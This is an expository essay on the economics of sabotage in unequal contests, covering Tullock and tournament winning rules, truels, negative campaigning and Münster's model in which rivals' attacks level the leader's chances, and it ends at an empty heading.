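# Sabotage of the leader in unequal contests, from tournament models to the race for advanced AI

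## Contests, leads and sabotage: the basic ideas

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends resources it cannot recover in order to win a prize. Elections, lawsuits, patent races, promotions, sports and wars are all contests. In an election, for example, neither the winner nor the loser gets the campaign money back. A contestant can spend its resources on raising its own output, which economists call effort. It can also spend them on sabotage, which lowers a rival's output or raises the rival's costs and so improves the saboteur's chance of winning. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic research by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), gives an example from the 1890s, when John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen solely to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they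 had just placed.

Contestants are rarely equal. The leader is the one with the highest expected output or the most advanced project, and anyone behind is a follower. In contests ranging from office promotions to the race for advanced AI, followers may respond to a lead by working harder, giving up or attacking the leader.

### Three winning rules

Any model of a contest needs a winning rule, a formula that turns the contestants' outputs into chances of winning. Economists call this a "contest success function". Most of the literature uses one of three such rules, according to *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023).

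Gordon Tullock's rule of 1980 gives each contestant a chance equal to its share of total output. If contestant i produces xᵢ, then

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

With r = 1, this is a lottery in which each unit of output counts as one ticket. A higher r makes the result more sensitive to differences in output.

The second rule comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Each contestant's measured output is what it put in plus a random term for luck, and the highest measured output wins. For two contestants,

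p₁ = G(x₁ − x₂),

where G(z) is the probability that contestant 2's luck beats contestant 1's by less than z. Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills triple in a day. The jump makes sense as a prize, one that keeps everybody lower down working for it.

Under the third rule, the all-pay auction, the highest output always wins, so luck matters only in a tie, when the tied contestants have equal chances. All bidders pay their bids whether they win or not. Tullock's formula approaches this rule as r grows without limit.

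Suppose one side produces 60 units and the other 40. The leader has a 60% chance of winning under the lottery and a 69% chance under Tullock's rule with r = 2. It has a 70% chance in a tournament where the difference in luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and +50, and it always wins the all-pay auction. Lazear and Rosen found that their tournament has a stable pair of efforts only if chance plays a large enough part. With too little chance, each side wants either to slightly exceed the other's effort or to make none, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable.

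### How inequality discourages effort

Take the lottery rule, two contestants and a prize worth V. Contestant 1 pays c₁ for each unit of effort and contestant 2 pays c₂, so contestant 1's expected payoff is

V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁.

Each side adds effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. For contestant 1 that means V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁, and for contestant 2 it means V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Solving the two together gives

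x₁ = V·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² and x₂ = V·c₁/(c₁ + c₂)².

A prize of 36 keeps the numbers whole:

| Unit costs | Effort | Spending by each side | Chances of winning | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9 and 9 | 9 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 9 and 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 and 4 | 8 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 16 and 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | 5 | 5/6 and 1/6 | 25 and 1 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 and 6 | 9 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 9 and 9 |

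In the first row, both sides put in 9 units, and one more unit would add about 1 to either side's expected winnings. That just covers a unit cost of 1 but not a unit cost of 2, so in the second row the contestant whose costs have doubled cuts back to 4 units. The other side then cuts back to 8, because a ninth unit would raise its chance of winning only from 66.7% to 69.2%, which is worth 0.92 and costs 1. Economists call this the discouragement effect, in which effort falls, often on both sides, when contestants are very unequal. In the third row, the follower still wins one time in six, but its expected gain after costs is only 1, and a small extra charge for entering would drive it out.

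In this example total effort equals V/(c₁ + c₂), so it depends only on the sum of the two costs. Two equal contestants with costs of 1.5 would also produce 12, so the drop from 18 to 12 between the first row and the second comes from the higher average cost of effort, not from inequality. With the average cost held at 1.5, inequality reduces each side's spending from 9 to 8. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives the matching result for contestants who differ in ability instead of cost. Both spend the same amount, which peaks at a quarter of the prize when they are equal.

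Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, go further and argue that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in one-shot contests. They construct a tournament in which an advantage multiplies one side's effort and shrinks the other's in proportion, with luck spread evenly over a range. Any inequality between the two sides then raises total effort. In many other models, whether inequality raises or lowers total effort depends on how the modeller introduces the inequality.

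The evidence is mixed too. Jennifer Brown found that professional golfers did worse when Tiger Woods was in the field, and a later study reported a similar effect of superstars in chess. But studies of sprinters and swimmers found that strong rivals improved performance. Laboratory results also conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues describe one experiment in which unequal budgets lowered total effort but unequal valuations of the prize made no significant difference, and another in which pairs of unequal ability put in more effort than equal pairs.

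Discouragement looks stronger in contests that unfold over time, where one early success can open a gap. In the patent-race models of Christopher Harris and John Vickers, a large enough lead makes the follower drop out, and efforts rise again as the gap shrinks. If each stage of a longer contest is an all-pay auction and only the final winner gets a prize, a contestant gives up as soon as it falls behind. But Drugov and Ryvkin point to a model by Alan Gelder in which the trailing side makes a last stand, because losing carries a penalty and contestants discount the future. A follower that fears what the winner will do to it may behave quite differently from one that would only miss a bonus.

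### Sabotage as a second activity

So far contestants could only work. Now let contestant i also direct an amount of sabotage sᵢⱼ at each rival j. In a field of n it has n decisions to make, one about effort and n − 1 about whom to harm and how much. Its expected payoff becomes

chance of winning × prize − cost of effort and sabotage,

or, in symbols, pᵢ(x, s)·V − cᵢ(xᵢ, sᵢ). If losers also receive something, V stands for the gap between the winner's prize and theirs. The cost term covers more than carrying out the act: Chowdhury and Gürtler include the expense of hiding it and the penalty if someone detects it.

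The best amount of sabotage against a given rival satisfies

(∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ) · V = ∂cᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ.

The left side is the marginal gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, and the right side is the marginal cost. If even the first unit of sabotage costs more than it gains, the best amount is zero. Suppose two rivals each produce 50 units under the lottery rule for a prize of 36. Destroying 10 of the rival's units raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 1/2 to 5/9, a gain worth 2. Destroying another 10 is worth 2.5. Because the gain keeps growing here, the condition gives a sensible stopping point only if the marginal cost grows faster, as it might if each further act made detection more likely.

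Amegashie (2013), in an overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, describes three ways modellers have represented sabotage. Sabotage can reduce the rival's output directly, lower the value the rival places on the prize, or raise the rival's cost per unit of effort. The table above shows the value of the third kind. If a contestant doubles the unit cost of an equal rival, the contest moves from the first row to the second. The saboteur's expected payoff rises from 9 to 16 and the rival's falls from 9 to 4, so the saboteur would pay up to 7 to double the rival's cost.

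The condition also shows why sharper competition can encourage sabotage as well as effort. If the winning rule responds strongly to output, a contestant gains more from producing an extra unit, but also from taking a unit away from a rival. Beviá and Corchón (2024) therefore describe a trade-off between meritocracy and sabotage in *Sabotage*, a chapter of their book on contests.

Chowdhury and Gürtler credit the economists Ronald Dye (1984) and Edward Lazear (1989) with first allowing for sabotage in contests. Dye's *The Trouble with Tournaments* is a three-page note against the enthusiasm for paying people by rank. It allows for sabotage, but its main objections are the difficulty of handicapping for ability, the instability that other pay schemes introduce, collusion among workers to take it easy, and the problem of choosing a winner when output has several dimensions. Lazear's *Pay Equality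 and Industrial Politics* centres on sabotage, which he defined as anything a worker does, at some cost, that reduces a colleague's output.

Lazear argued that when pay depends on relative performance, a smaller gap between winners and losers reduces the reward for harming colleagues. This supports a claim personnel managers often make, that fairly equal pay keeps the peace among staff, which he thought far from obvious because the better workers may resent it. In the condition above, narrowing the gap lowers V, which normally lowers the best amount of sabotage. But V also drives effort. As Amegashie notes, narrowing the gap reduces both effort and sabotage, so output rises only if sabotage falls enough, which is most likely where it was widespread to begin with. In laboratory experiments, sabotage did grow as the gap between prizes widened, and participants who played the employer responded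 by narrowing it.

Lazear suggested other remedies, such as recruiting from outside or keeping competitors apart. Before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries, apparently because candidates who worked side by side at head office did each other more harm. All these remedies require an organiser who sets the prizes and decides who competes with whom. A war has no such organiser, and the size of the prize depends on what victory is worth.

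### Acts that resemble sabotage

Sabotage differs from punishment and spite in its motive, which is material benefit. A worker who pays to have a colleague fined for shirking, with no promotion at stake, is punishing the breach of a norm and expects no such benefit. Burma's military junta presented the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage because it removed a political rival, whose party won 59% of the vote in the 1990 election. Spite also brings no material benefit. In "money-burning" experiments, participants can pay to destroy other people's winnings even though they gain nothing by it, whereas a saboteur would keep the money.

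Cheating is harder to separate from sabotage because the two overlap. An athlete who takes a banned drug cheats, but he distorts only his own performance. Sonny Liston allegedly put an irritant on his gloves in a heavyweight title fight against Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali. That would have been both cheating and sabotage, because it broke the rules and impaired his opponent. Some sabotage, such as negative election advertising, breaks no rule.

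Espionage means taking a rival's knowledge. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the Watergate break-in of 1972, an attempt to collect information from the Democratic Party's headquarters, among their examples of sabotage, and stolen information can be used to damage its owner. Espionage directly raises the follower's output, however, whereas sabotage lowers the leader's. In the contest of 60 units against 40 under the lottery rule, a follower that steals enough know-how to reach 50 raises its chance from 40% to about 45%. If it instead knocks the leader down to 50, its chance rises to about 44%. Both are cases of levelling, a narrowing of the gap between the contestants' chances, and the follower may hardly care which it gets. But theft leaves a total output of 110 units and sabotage leaves 90. The larger total is much better if the output is a medicine, and much worse if it is a weapon.

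### What a lead does once rivals can attack

The discouragement effect suggests that a big enough lead protects the leader, because followers lose heart. Sabotage complicates this, as the two-player example shows. Suppose a contestant can double a rival's unit cost from 1 to 2, and both then choose their efforts again. The attack is worth 7 to an equal with a unit cost of 1, 5 to a follower with a cost of 2, and only about 2 to a follower with a cost of 5. A bigger lead therefore seems to deter an attack of a given size, but it increases the gain from an attack that removes the lead entirely. Dragging the leader down to the follower's own level is worth 5 to the follower with a cost of 2 and 8 to the one with a cost of 5, though closing the larger gap requires more damage and will probably cost more.

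A contest between two is also a special case, since neither contestant has to choose a target. The best-known models have three or more contestants, and the attacks fall mainly on the leader. Anyone modelling unequal contests with sabotage therefore has to work out whether a large lead deters rivals or prompts them to attack the leader.

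## Why rivals attack the leader and chances even out

### The three-way duel

In a contest of three, the strongest contestant can have a poor chance of winning, because each of the others gains most by eliminating it. The oldest illustration is a gunfight puzzle that has appeared in puzzle books since the 1930s. In the version called *Triple Duel*, Smith never misses, Brown hits his target 80% of the time and Jones 50%. The three draw lots for the order of firing, then take turns firing single shots, aimed wherever they like, until only one is alive.

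Smith and Brown should fire at each other, since each would rather face Jones afterwards. Jones should fire into the ground. If he killed Brown, Smith would certainly kill him next. If he killed Smith, Brown would have the next shot, and Jones would survive only one time in nine. If he misses on purpose, the other two shoot at each other until one is dead, and he gets the first shot at the survivor.

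In the first fight, Smith and Brown are equally likely to fire first. If Smith fires first, he kills Brown. If Brown fires first, he kills Smith four times in five, and when he misses, Smith kills him. Smith therefore survives this fight with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 3/5, and Brown with probability 2/5.

Jones then fires first at the winner. Against Smith he has only one shot, so his chance is 1/2. Against Brown he may have several. His chance J satisfies J = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5)J, because after a miss by each man they are back where they started, and this gives J = 5/9. Putting the steps together:

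| | Calculation | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (100%) | 3/5 × 1/2 | 30% |
| Brown (80%) | 2/5 × 4/9 | 17.8% |
| Jones (50%) | 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 5/9 | 52.2% |

The worst shot is more likely to survive than the other two combined.

In his essay *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?* (1954), the economist Martin Shubik used a three-way duel, usually called a "truel", as a model of rivalry, with elections and relations between countries in mind. He suggested that a weak country could gain from standing between two stronger ones in conflict. His rules differ from the puzzle's, as Ferguson explains in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, because Shubik draws the next shooter at random before every shot. Jones can no longer guarantee himself the first shot at the survivor by waiting, so he does better to join Brown in firing at Smith.

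With the same hit rates, each man's chance of landing the first hit is proportional to his accuracy. Smith lands it with probability 100/230, or 43%, and then beats Jones two times in three, so his overall chance of survival is 29.0%. If Brown or Jones lands the first hit, Smith dies and the other two fight on, with odds of 80 to 50 in Brown's favor. Overall, Brown survives 34.8% of the time and Jones 36.2%, so under these rules the less accurate a man is, the more likely he is to survive.

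Skill can be a handicap, so some players would choose to have less of it. Ferguson lets the three players choose their hit rates one after another before playing Shubik's game. The first chooses 50%, the second 100% and the third slightly less than 50%. The third player is the worst shot but has the best chance of winning, 5/12, compared with 1/3 for the perfect shot and 1/4 for the first player.

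The best shot can remain the favourite even when both opponents fire at them. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral (2006) find that under Shubik's rules the best shot is the most likely winner over a larger range of hit rates than either opponent. With hit rates of 100%, 50% and 20%, for example, the chances of winning are 49%, 29% and 22%, because the two weaker shots miss too often to offset the best shot's accuracy.

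The two strongest contestants do not always have to fight each other. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes a three-person duel with a fixed order, in which the two better shots fire before the weakest and nobody wins the prize if all three pass in a row. The two better shots can therefore pass and force the weakest to shoot at someone. This can make the strongest the most likely survivor, but it requires tacit cooperation. The usual outcome, in which the two strongest fire at each other, remains possible under the same rules.

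### Attacks on the front-runner in elections

In *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, Skaperdas and Grofman (1995) apply similar reasoning to elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidates can promote themselves, which is effort, or attack an opponent, which is sabotage. With two candidates, the front-runner promotes more and attacks less than the challenger. With three, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so any attack either comes from the front-runner or is aimed at the front-runner. A third candidate who is far behind attacks nobody.

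*Going Negative in Comparative Perspective* reports that when Theilmann and Wilhite put hypothetical races to political consultants in 1998, all the consultants chose the strategies this model predicts, going negative when behind and positive when ahead. This is useful evidence about how professionals think, although consultants have less at stake when answering a questionnaire than when running a campaign.

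The third candidate may even win. Richman (2020), in *Victory by the Weakest*, gives the example of Creigh Deeds, who was third in the polls and had the smallest budget in Virginia's 2009 Democratic primary for governor. One of his rivals began attacking the other. Deeds partly joined in while also promoting himself, and won the primary. In Richman's model, the third candidate can win when the two leaders are so close that each must keep attacking the other. If either turned on the third candidate instead, the other leader would win.

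Richman's model and Skaperdas and Grofman's agree that the leading candidates have strong reasons to attack each other. Skaperdas and Grofman find that a third candidate who trails by a large margin and mainly acts as a spoiler stays positive. In Richman's model, the third candidate is close enough to win, and sometimes can do so only by attacking the front-runner. Richman presents this as one reason his model overturns Skaperdas and Grofman's conclusions, but their finding concerns a candidate much further behind.

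### Why damage to the stronger rival is worth more

A bullet either removes a rival or does nothing, but most sabotage is a matter of degree. A contestant can slow a rival slightly, then slow it further, while also working on its own output. The best-known model of this kind is by the economist Johannes Münster. Münster (2007), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, takes three or more colleagues competing for one promotion. They know one another's abilities well, though their boss may not. In the simplest version of the model, contestant i's output is

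output = own effort − sabotage received + luck,

or qᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼᵢ + εᵢ, where sⱼᵢ is the damage that contestant j does to contestant i. All contestants choose their effort and sabotage at the same time, before they know how lucky anyone will be. The highest output wins. Luck has the same distribution for everyone, and one contestant's luck reveals nothing about another's.

Suppose a contestant faces a strong rival and a weak one. It wins only if it beats both. At some given level of its own luck, let its chance of beating the strong rival be 40% and its chance of beating the weak one 80%. Its chance of beating both is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Now let it destroy one unit of a rival's output, and suppose this adds 5 percentage points to its chance against that rival:

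- If it damages the strong rival, its chance of winning becomes 0.45 × 0.8 = 36%.
- If it damages the weak rival, its chance becomes 0.4 × 0.85 = 34%.

Attacking the strong rival is worth twice as much as attacking the weak one. The contestant must beat both to win and is likely to beat the weak rival, so a gain against the strong rival is usually useful, but a gain against the weak one is wasted whenever the strong one wins.

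The two gains need not both be 5 points, because a unit of damage might shift a close race with the weak rival more than a lopsided race with the strong one. In this example, attacking the weak rival would have to add 10 points to be as good as attacking the strong one. Münster rules this out by assuming that the distribution of luck is log-concave, which means that a unit of damage brings a larger proportional gain against a rival who is harder to beat. Most commonly used distributions, including the normal bell curve, have this property.

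In every equilibrium, therefore, contestants sabotage a rival with higher expected output at least as much as they sabotage one with lower expected output. Münster connects this with psychological studies in which some victims of workplace bullying were more conscientious and achievement-oriented than other workers, though his model also allows for victims who are easier to harm.

Sabotage by third parties narrows the gap between any two contestants but never reverses it. If it pushed the stronger contestant below the weaker one, the weaker one would become the more dangerous rival and the better target. In the duel, by contrast, attackers cannot stop halfway, because one accurate shot puts the best player out of the game.

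### Why everyone can end up with the same chance

The levelling is complete if two further conditions hold. First, each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, however much the victim has already suffered. Second, the saboteur's cost depends only on its total sabotage, not on how it divides it among its rivals.

An interior equilibrium is an outcome in which every contestant chooses a positive amount of every activity, including sabotage of every rival, and nobody can gain by changing their plan. Suppose contestant 1 had a better chance of winning than contestant 2. Contestant 3, who sabotages both, could then improve its own chance at no extra cost by moving one unit of sabotage from contestant 2 to contestant 1. This would contradict the equilibrium, so contestants 1 and 2 must have equal chances. The same argument applies to every other pair, so each of the n contestants wins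 with probability 1/n, however much they differ in ability.

Chances even out only with at least three contestants, because with two there is no third party to redirect its attacks. Münster shows that chances are equal even if not everyone attacks everyone, as long as two contestants sabotage all their rivals or each contestant is attacked by at least two others.

A worked case makes the size of the effect clearer. Take one leader and two followers. Each has costs of

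(c/2) × (effort² + total sabotage²),

with c = 1 for the leader and c = 1.25 for the followers, so that any given amount of effort or sabotage costs a follower 25% more. Let the prize be worth 3. Suppose also that luck varies enough that, when chances are equal, extra output raises the chance of winning by one third per unit. A small increase in output is then worth 1 per unit.

Each contestant adds effort until the marginal cost, c × effort, equals 1, so the leader's effort is 1 and each follower's is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Destroying a rival's output is worth half as much as producing more, because it helps against one of the two rivals instead of both. The leader therefore carries out 0.5 units of sabotage in total and each follower 0.4, which makes 1.3 for all three contestants.

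Chances are equal only if the leader receives 0.2 more sabotage than each follower, which cancels its 0.2 lead in effort. The 1.3 units of sabotage then split into 0.567 against the leader and 0.367 against each follower.

| | Leader | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sabotage received | 0.567 | 0.367 |
| Expected output | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cost of effort and sabotage | 0.625 | 0.5 |
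| Expected payoff | 0.375 | 0.5 |

For instance, the leader might split its attacks equally between the followers, while each follower aims 0.283 at the leader and 0.117 at the other follower. Many other divisions with the same totals are just as stable, so the model determines how much damage each contestant does and suffers, but not how each divides its attacks between its rivals.

The model assumes that chance plays a large enough part, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. Otherwise, contestants will want to abandon these plans for very different ones. It also assumes that damage from different saboteurs adds up. In a model that Chen published in 2003, the harm from one attack depends on how much the victim is already suffering from other attacks, and the contestant with the highest expected output does not always attract the most sabotage.

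### Why the ablest may stay out

In the worked case the leader wins no more often than its followers but spends more, so it gains the least from competing. If each of the three could earn 0.4 by doing something else, only the leader would prefer to stay out, and one of the two less able contestants would win. A firm that uses promotion contests to find its best people would then do worse than if it chose by lottery, which would pick the best candidate some of the time.

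The leader works harder for no better chance of winning because it chooses its effort at the same moment as its rivals choose their sabotage. Given what the rivals are doing, producing less would lower its chance. The rivals expect the leader's higher effort, so they direct more sabotage at it.

Greater ability lowers the cost of any given effort, but it also leads a contestant to put in more effort, which adds to their costs and which rivals then cancel out. The second effect is larger when, as in the worked case, cost rises as a power of effort and effort adds to output one for one. If cost rises exponentially, the two effects are equal. If it rises faster still, ability has little influence on how much effort contestants choose, and the most able contestants gain most. Münster's participation result therefore holds only for some cost functions, whereas his result on equal chances holds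 for all those discussed here, as long as the equilibrium is interior.

An organiser can keep the ablest in the contest by paying everyone a fixed amount to take part, although the less able would then receive more than they need to stay. Contestants still have a reason to sabotage strong rivals in a knockout, where each faces only one opponent at a time. A semi-finalist wants a weak opponent in the final, and so has a reason to sabotage the stronger contestant in the other semi-final.

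Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that losing the best contestants does the most harm where society depends on their efforts in particular, as in a patent race whose results benefit others. Staying out is also easier in a patent race, which a firm can decline to enter, than in an arms race, where a country may suffer from its rivals' success whether or not it competes.

### How large a lead sabotage can cancel

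Chances are equal only if the followers together sabotage the leader enough to bring it down to their own level. We can find the limit in the worked case by holding the leader's costs fixed and raising the followers' costs. The followers then put in less effort and carry out less sabotage, while the gap they have to close grows, so they aim more of their sabotage at the leader and less at each other.

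When the two followers' costs are 1.6 times the leader's, they aim all their sabotage at the leader and none at each other. Each follower's effort is 1/1.6 = 0.625. Each directs 0.3125 of sabotage at the leader, for a total of 0.625, so the leader's expected output is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The leader directs 0.25 at each follower, whose expected output is therefore also 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. If the followers' costs are any higher, they still aim all their sabotage at the leader, but the leader's expected output remains above theirs.

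The next table compares the leader's position with and without sabotage at several distances. The prize stays at 3, and the spread of luck is the same throughout. Luck is assumed to follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Münster also uses as an example.

| Followers' costs relative to leader's | Leader's chance without sabotage | Leader's chance with sabotage | Leader's payoff without sabotage | Leader's payoff with sabotage |
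|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1.25 | 49% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 56% | 33% | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 63% | 61% | 1.35 | 1.09 |

Up to the limit of 1.6, a longer lead doesn't improve the leader's chance of winning, because the followers' sabotage cancels the advantage. Beyond the limit, the leader's chance recovers quickly. When the followers' costs are three times the leader's, sabotage lowers that chance by only about two percentage points. The followers still direct all their sabotage at the leader, but they can manage little of it, and the leader's own attacks on them offset most of the damage. In this model, a leader is therefore most exposed to sabotage when its lead is moderate, while a very large lead protects it.

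The limit also depends on how many contestants are strong. With two strong contestants and one weak one, chances can remain equal until the weak one's costs reach 2.5 times those of the others. At that point the weak contestant's effort is only 0.4, but the strong contestants spend all their sabotage on each other and bring each other's expected output down to 0.4 as well. The weak contestant is much like Jones, who leaves the better shots to fire at each other. Beyond 2.5, it is too weak to keep up even though nobody attacks it.

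Adding followers helps them less than one might expect. Against a single leader, the limit rises from 1.6 with two followers to 1.8 with three, and never exceeds 2. Each follower sabotages less as the field grows, because damaging the leader improves its position against only one of many rivals, and the other followers benefit from that damage without having to cause it.

The ease of sabotage matters much more. In Münster's example, a follower that is worse than the leader at producing is equally worse at sabotage. If the two followers instead find effort harder than the leader does but sabotage just as easy, each can aim 0.5 units of sabotage at the leader, which together is enough to cancel its entire effort of 1. By the same calculation as before, the limit rises from 1.6 to 4. Followers who are poor only at producing can therefore erase a lead that would be safe if they were also poor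 at sabotage.

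## Why the leader may be spared, or may be the attacker

In Münster's model, contestants sabotage the leader so much that everyone can end up with the same chance of winning. In other models, the followers may attack nobody or each other, or the leader may have more reason to attack than they do.

### Free riding among the followers

If a leader produces 4 units and two followers produce 2 each, the lottery rule gives the leader a 50% chance of winning and each follower 25%. If one follower destroys a unit of the leader's output, total output falls from 8 to 7 and each follower's chance rises to 2/7, or 28.6%, even though only one of them sabotaged the leader. If that follower had produced an extra unit instead, its own chance would have risen to 3/9, or 33.3%, and the other follower's would have fallen to 22.2%.

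Each follower would therefore prefer to free ride on the other's attack. Suppose the prize is worth 28. If the unit is destroyed, each follower gains 1 and the leader loses 2. If the attack costs 1.5, neither follower will pay for it alone, though both would gain by splitting the cost.

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied sabotage in lobbying, where an interest group can promote its own case or undermine a particular rival's. He concluded that sabotage occurs mainly in contests with few contestants, because undermining one rival also helps all the others.

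The incentive to sabotage a rival falls quickly as the number of contestants grows. Suppose a contestant produces x out of a total of S and wins with probability x/S. Producing a small extra unit raises its chance of winning by (S − x)/S², and destroying a rival's unit raises it by x/S². The second gain divided by the first is x/(S − x), the contestant's odds of winning. Among n equal contestants those odds are 1 to n − 1, so destroying a unit is worth half as much as producing one in a field of three, a quarter in a field of five and a ninth in a field of ten.

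Each contestant produces until another unit of output is worth what it costs. In a field of n, the first unit of sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 1/(n − 1) as much as a unit of output. If destroying a unit costs a quarter as much as producing one, sabotage is worthwhile in a field of three or four, breaks even in a field of five and is a net loss in a field of six. The same ratio holds in Münster's tournament when contestants are equally likely to win.

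Adding contestants normally raises total spending in a contest. As Amegashie explains, Konrad showed that this need not happen when sabotage is possible, because contestants have less reason to sabotage each other when there are more of them.

Free riding restrains small attacks better than large ones. Suppose five contestants produce the same amount, so each has a 20% chance of winning, and one of them can eliminate its rivals one at a time. Its chance rises to 25% after the first removal, 33% after the second, 50% after the third and 100% after the fourth, so each removal is worth more than the one before. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) models online communities whose members evaluate one another's work. The model has the same property, so a member who finds it worthwhile to sabotage one strong rival will sabotage all of them. Konrad's argument is therefore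 most convincing where each further act of sabotage takes considerably more effort than the last, or where no single contestant can do much damage.

### When the leader gains most from sabotage

Under the lottery rule, the value of sabotage relative to effort equals a contestant's odds of winning, so the leader has more reason to attack than its followers have. A contestant with a better than even chance of winning gains more from destroying a unit of a rival's output than from producing one of its own.

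In the example with outputs of 4, 2 and 2, the leader can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 57.1% by destroying one unit of either follower's output. This gain of 7.1 percentage points is twice what a follower gets from destroying a unit. Under the lottery rule, the other contestants divide a victim's lost chance of winning in proportion to their outputs, so the largest producer gains the most and has the least reason to wait for someone else to act.

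These incentives are reversed in Skaperdas and Grofman's two-candidate election, where the front-runner attacks less than the challenger. Lazear and Rosen's tournament falls between these two cases. With two contestants, only the difference between their outputs matters, so for both the leader and the follower, destroying a unit of the rival's output is worth exactly as much as producing one. A strong contestant may also sabotage because of later rounds, as in some knockout contests where only the strongest does so.

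### How the winning rule affects the choice of target

The lottery rule also removes the reason for singling out the leader. A follower's chance of winning is its own output divided by the total, and destroying a unit of output lowers the total by the same amount whichever rival loses it. If the follower in the example destroys a unit of the other follower's output, its chance rises to 2/7, the same as if it had attacked the leader. It should therefore attack whichever rival takes less effort to damage.

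Tullock's general formula shows when this changes. Let T stand for x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ. Destroying a small unit of rival j's output raises contestant i's chance by

r · xᵢʳ · xⱼʳ⁻¹ / T².

Only the term xⱼʳ⁻¹ depends on the target. It equals 1 for every rival when r = 1, is larger for stronger rivals when r is above 1, and is larger for weaker rivals when r is below 1. The next table shows a follower's chance of winning in the same example. In the last row, the contestant with the highest sum of output and luck wins, where luck follows a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.3 units.

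| Winning rule | No sabotage | Leader loses one unit | Other follower loses one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock's rule, r = ½ | 29.3% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Lottery, r = 1 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Tullock's rule, r = 2 | 16.7% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Highest output wins, with luck | 10.7% | 21.2% | 11.4% |

In the last row, attacking the leader benefits the follower nearly 14 times as much as attacking the other follower. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the extreme case, in which a contestant is certain that one rival will beat all the others. The contestant then wins only if it beats that rival, so it gains nothing by damaging anyone else.

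The type of damage matters as much as the rule. So far each attack has destroyed a fixed amount of output, as when a thief steals one truckload of goods from a factory. Other attacks destroy a share of the target's output, as when a power cut stops everything a factory makes while it lasts, so a larger factory loses more. An attack that destroys a quarter of its target's output takes 1 unit from the leader but only half a unit from a follower. Under the lottery rule, it raises the attacker's chance of winning to 28.6% if aimed at the leader and to 26.7% if aimed at the other follower. Under Tullock's rule, this kind of attack always helps the attacker most when it hits the strongest rival, whatever the value of r.

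Amegashie notes that, with two contestants, the lottery rule can describe a contest in which the highest output wins but luck multiplies output instead of being added to it, as in Münster's tournament. The luck must follow an exponential distribution. With three or more contestants, an inverse exponential distribution gives the same rule. Multiplying output by luck is equivalent to adding a luck term to the logarithm of output, and equal steps in the logarithm are equal percentage changes in output. Münster's argument for attacking the leader therefore also holds under the lottery rule, provided that sabotage destroys a percentage of output instead of a fixed amount.

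With only two contestants, the leader and the follower have equally strong motives for sabotage when the damage is proportional to the rival's output. Under the lottery rule, destroying 1% of the rival's output raises a contestant's chance of winning by about 1% of the product of the two contestants' chances. For either side, that is 0.25 percentage points in an even contest and 0.09 points when the odds are 90 to 10. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) study a two-player model with this kind of damage in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*. They find that the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the two are close in productivity.

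### More than one prize

Contestants may also care about avoiding last place. In the previous section's example, a contestant with a given level of luck had a 40% chance of beating a strong rival and an 80% chance of beating a weak one. It comes last if it loses to both, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. Sabotage that adds 5 percentage points to its chance against the strong rival reduces this to 0.55 × 0.2 = 11%. The same increase against the weak rival reduces it to 0.6 × 0.15 = 9%. A contestant that wants to avoid last place therefore gains three times as much by attacking the weak rival, whereas one that wants to come first gains twice as much by attacking the strong one.

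*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) models a contest among three contestants, with a prize for each place. Each contestant does best to attack the stronger of its two rivals if the second and third prizes are equal and, under a common assumption about luck, the weaker if the first and second prizes are equal. Between these extremes, the best target depends on the sizes of the prizes and the distribution of luck. Under some conditions, the two abler contestants attack the least able, who attacks the middle one, so nobody attacks the best.

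Wang and a co-author (2006) reached a similar conclusion about promotions in an earlier paper in Chinese. When employees differ in ability, promoting all but one of them makes the most able employee less likely to attract the most sabotage and more likely to win promotion. If they are equally able, the firm does better to promote only one.

Followers who are content with second place threaten the leader less than followers who care only about first place.

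### Relative skill

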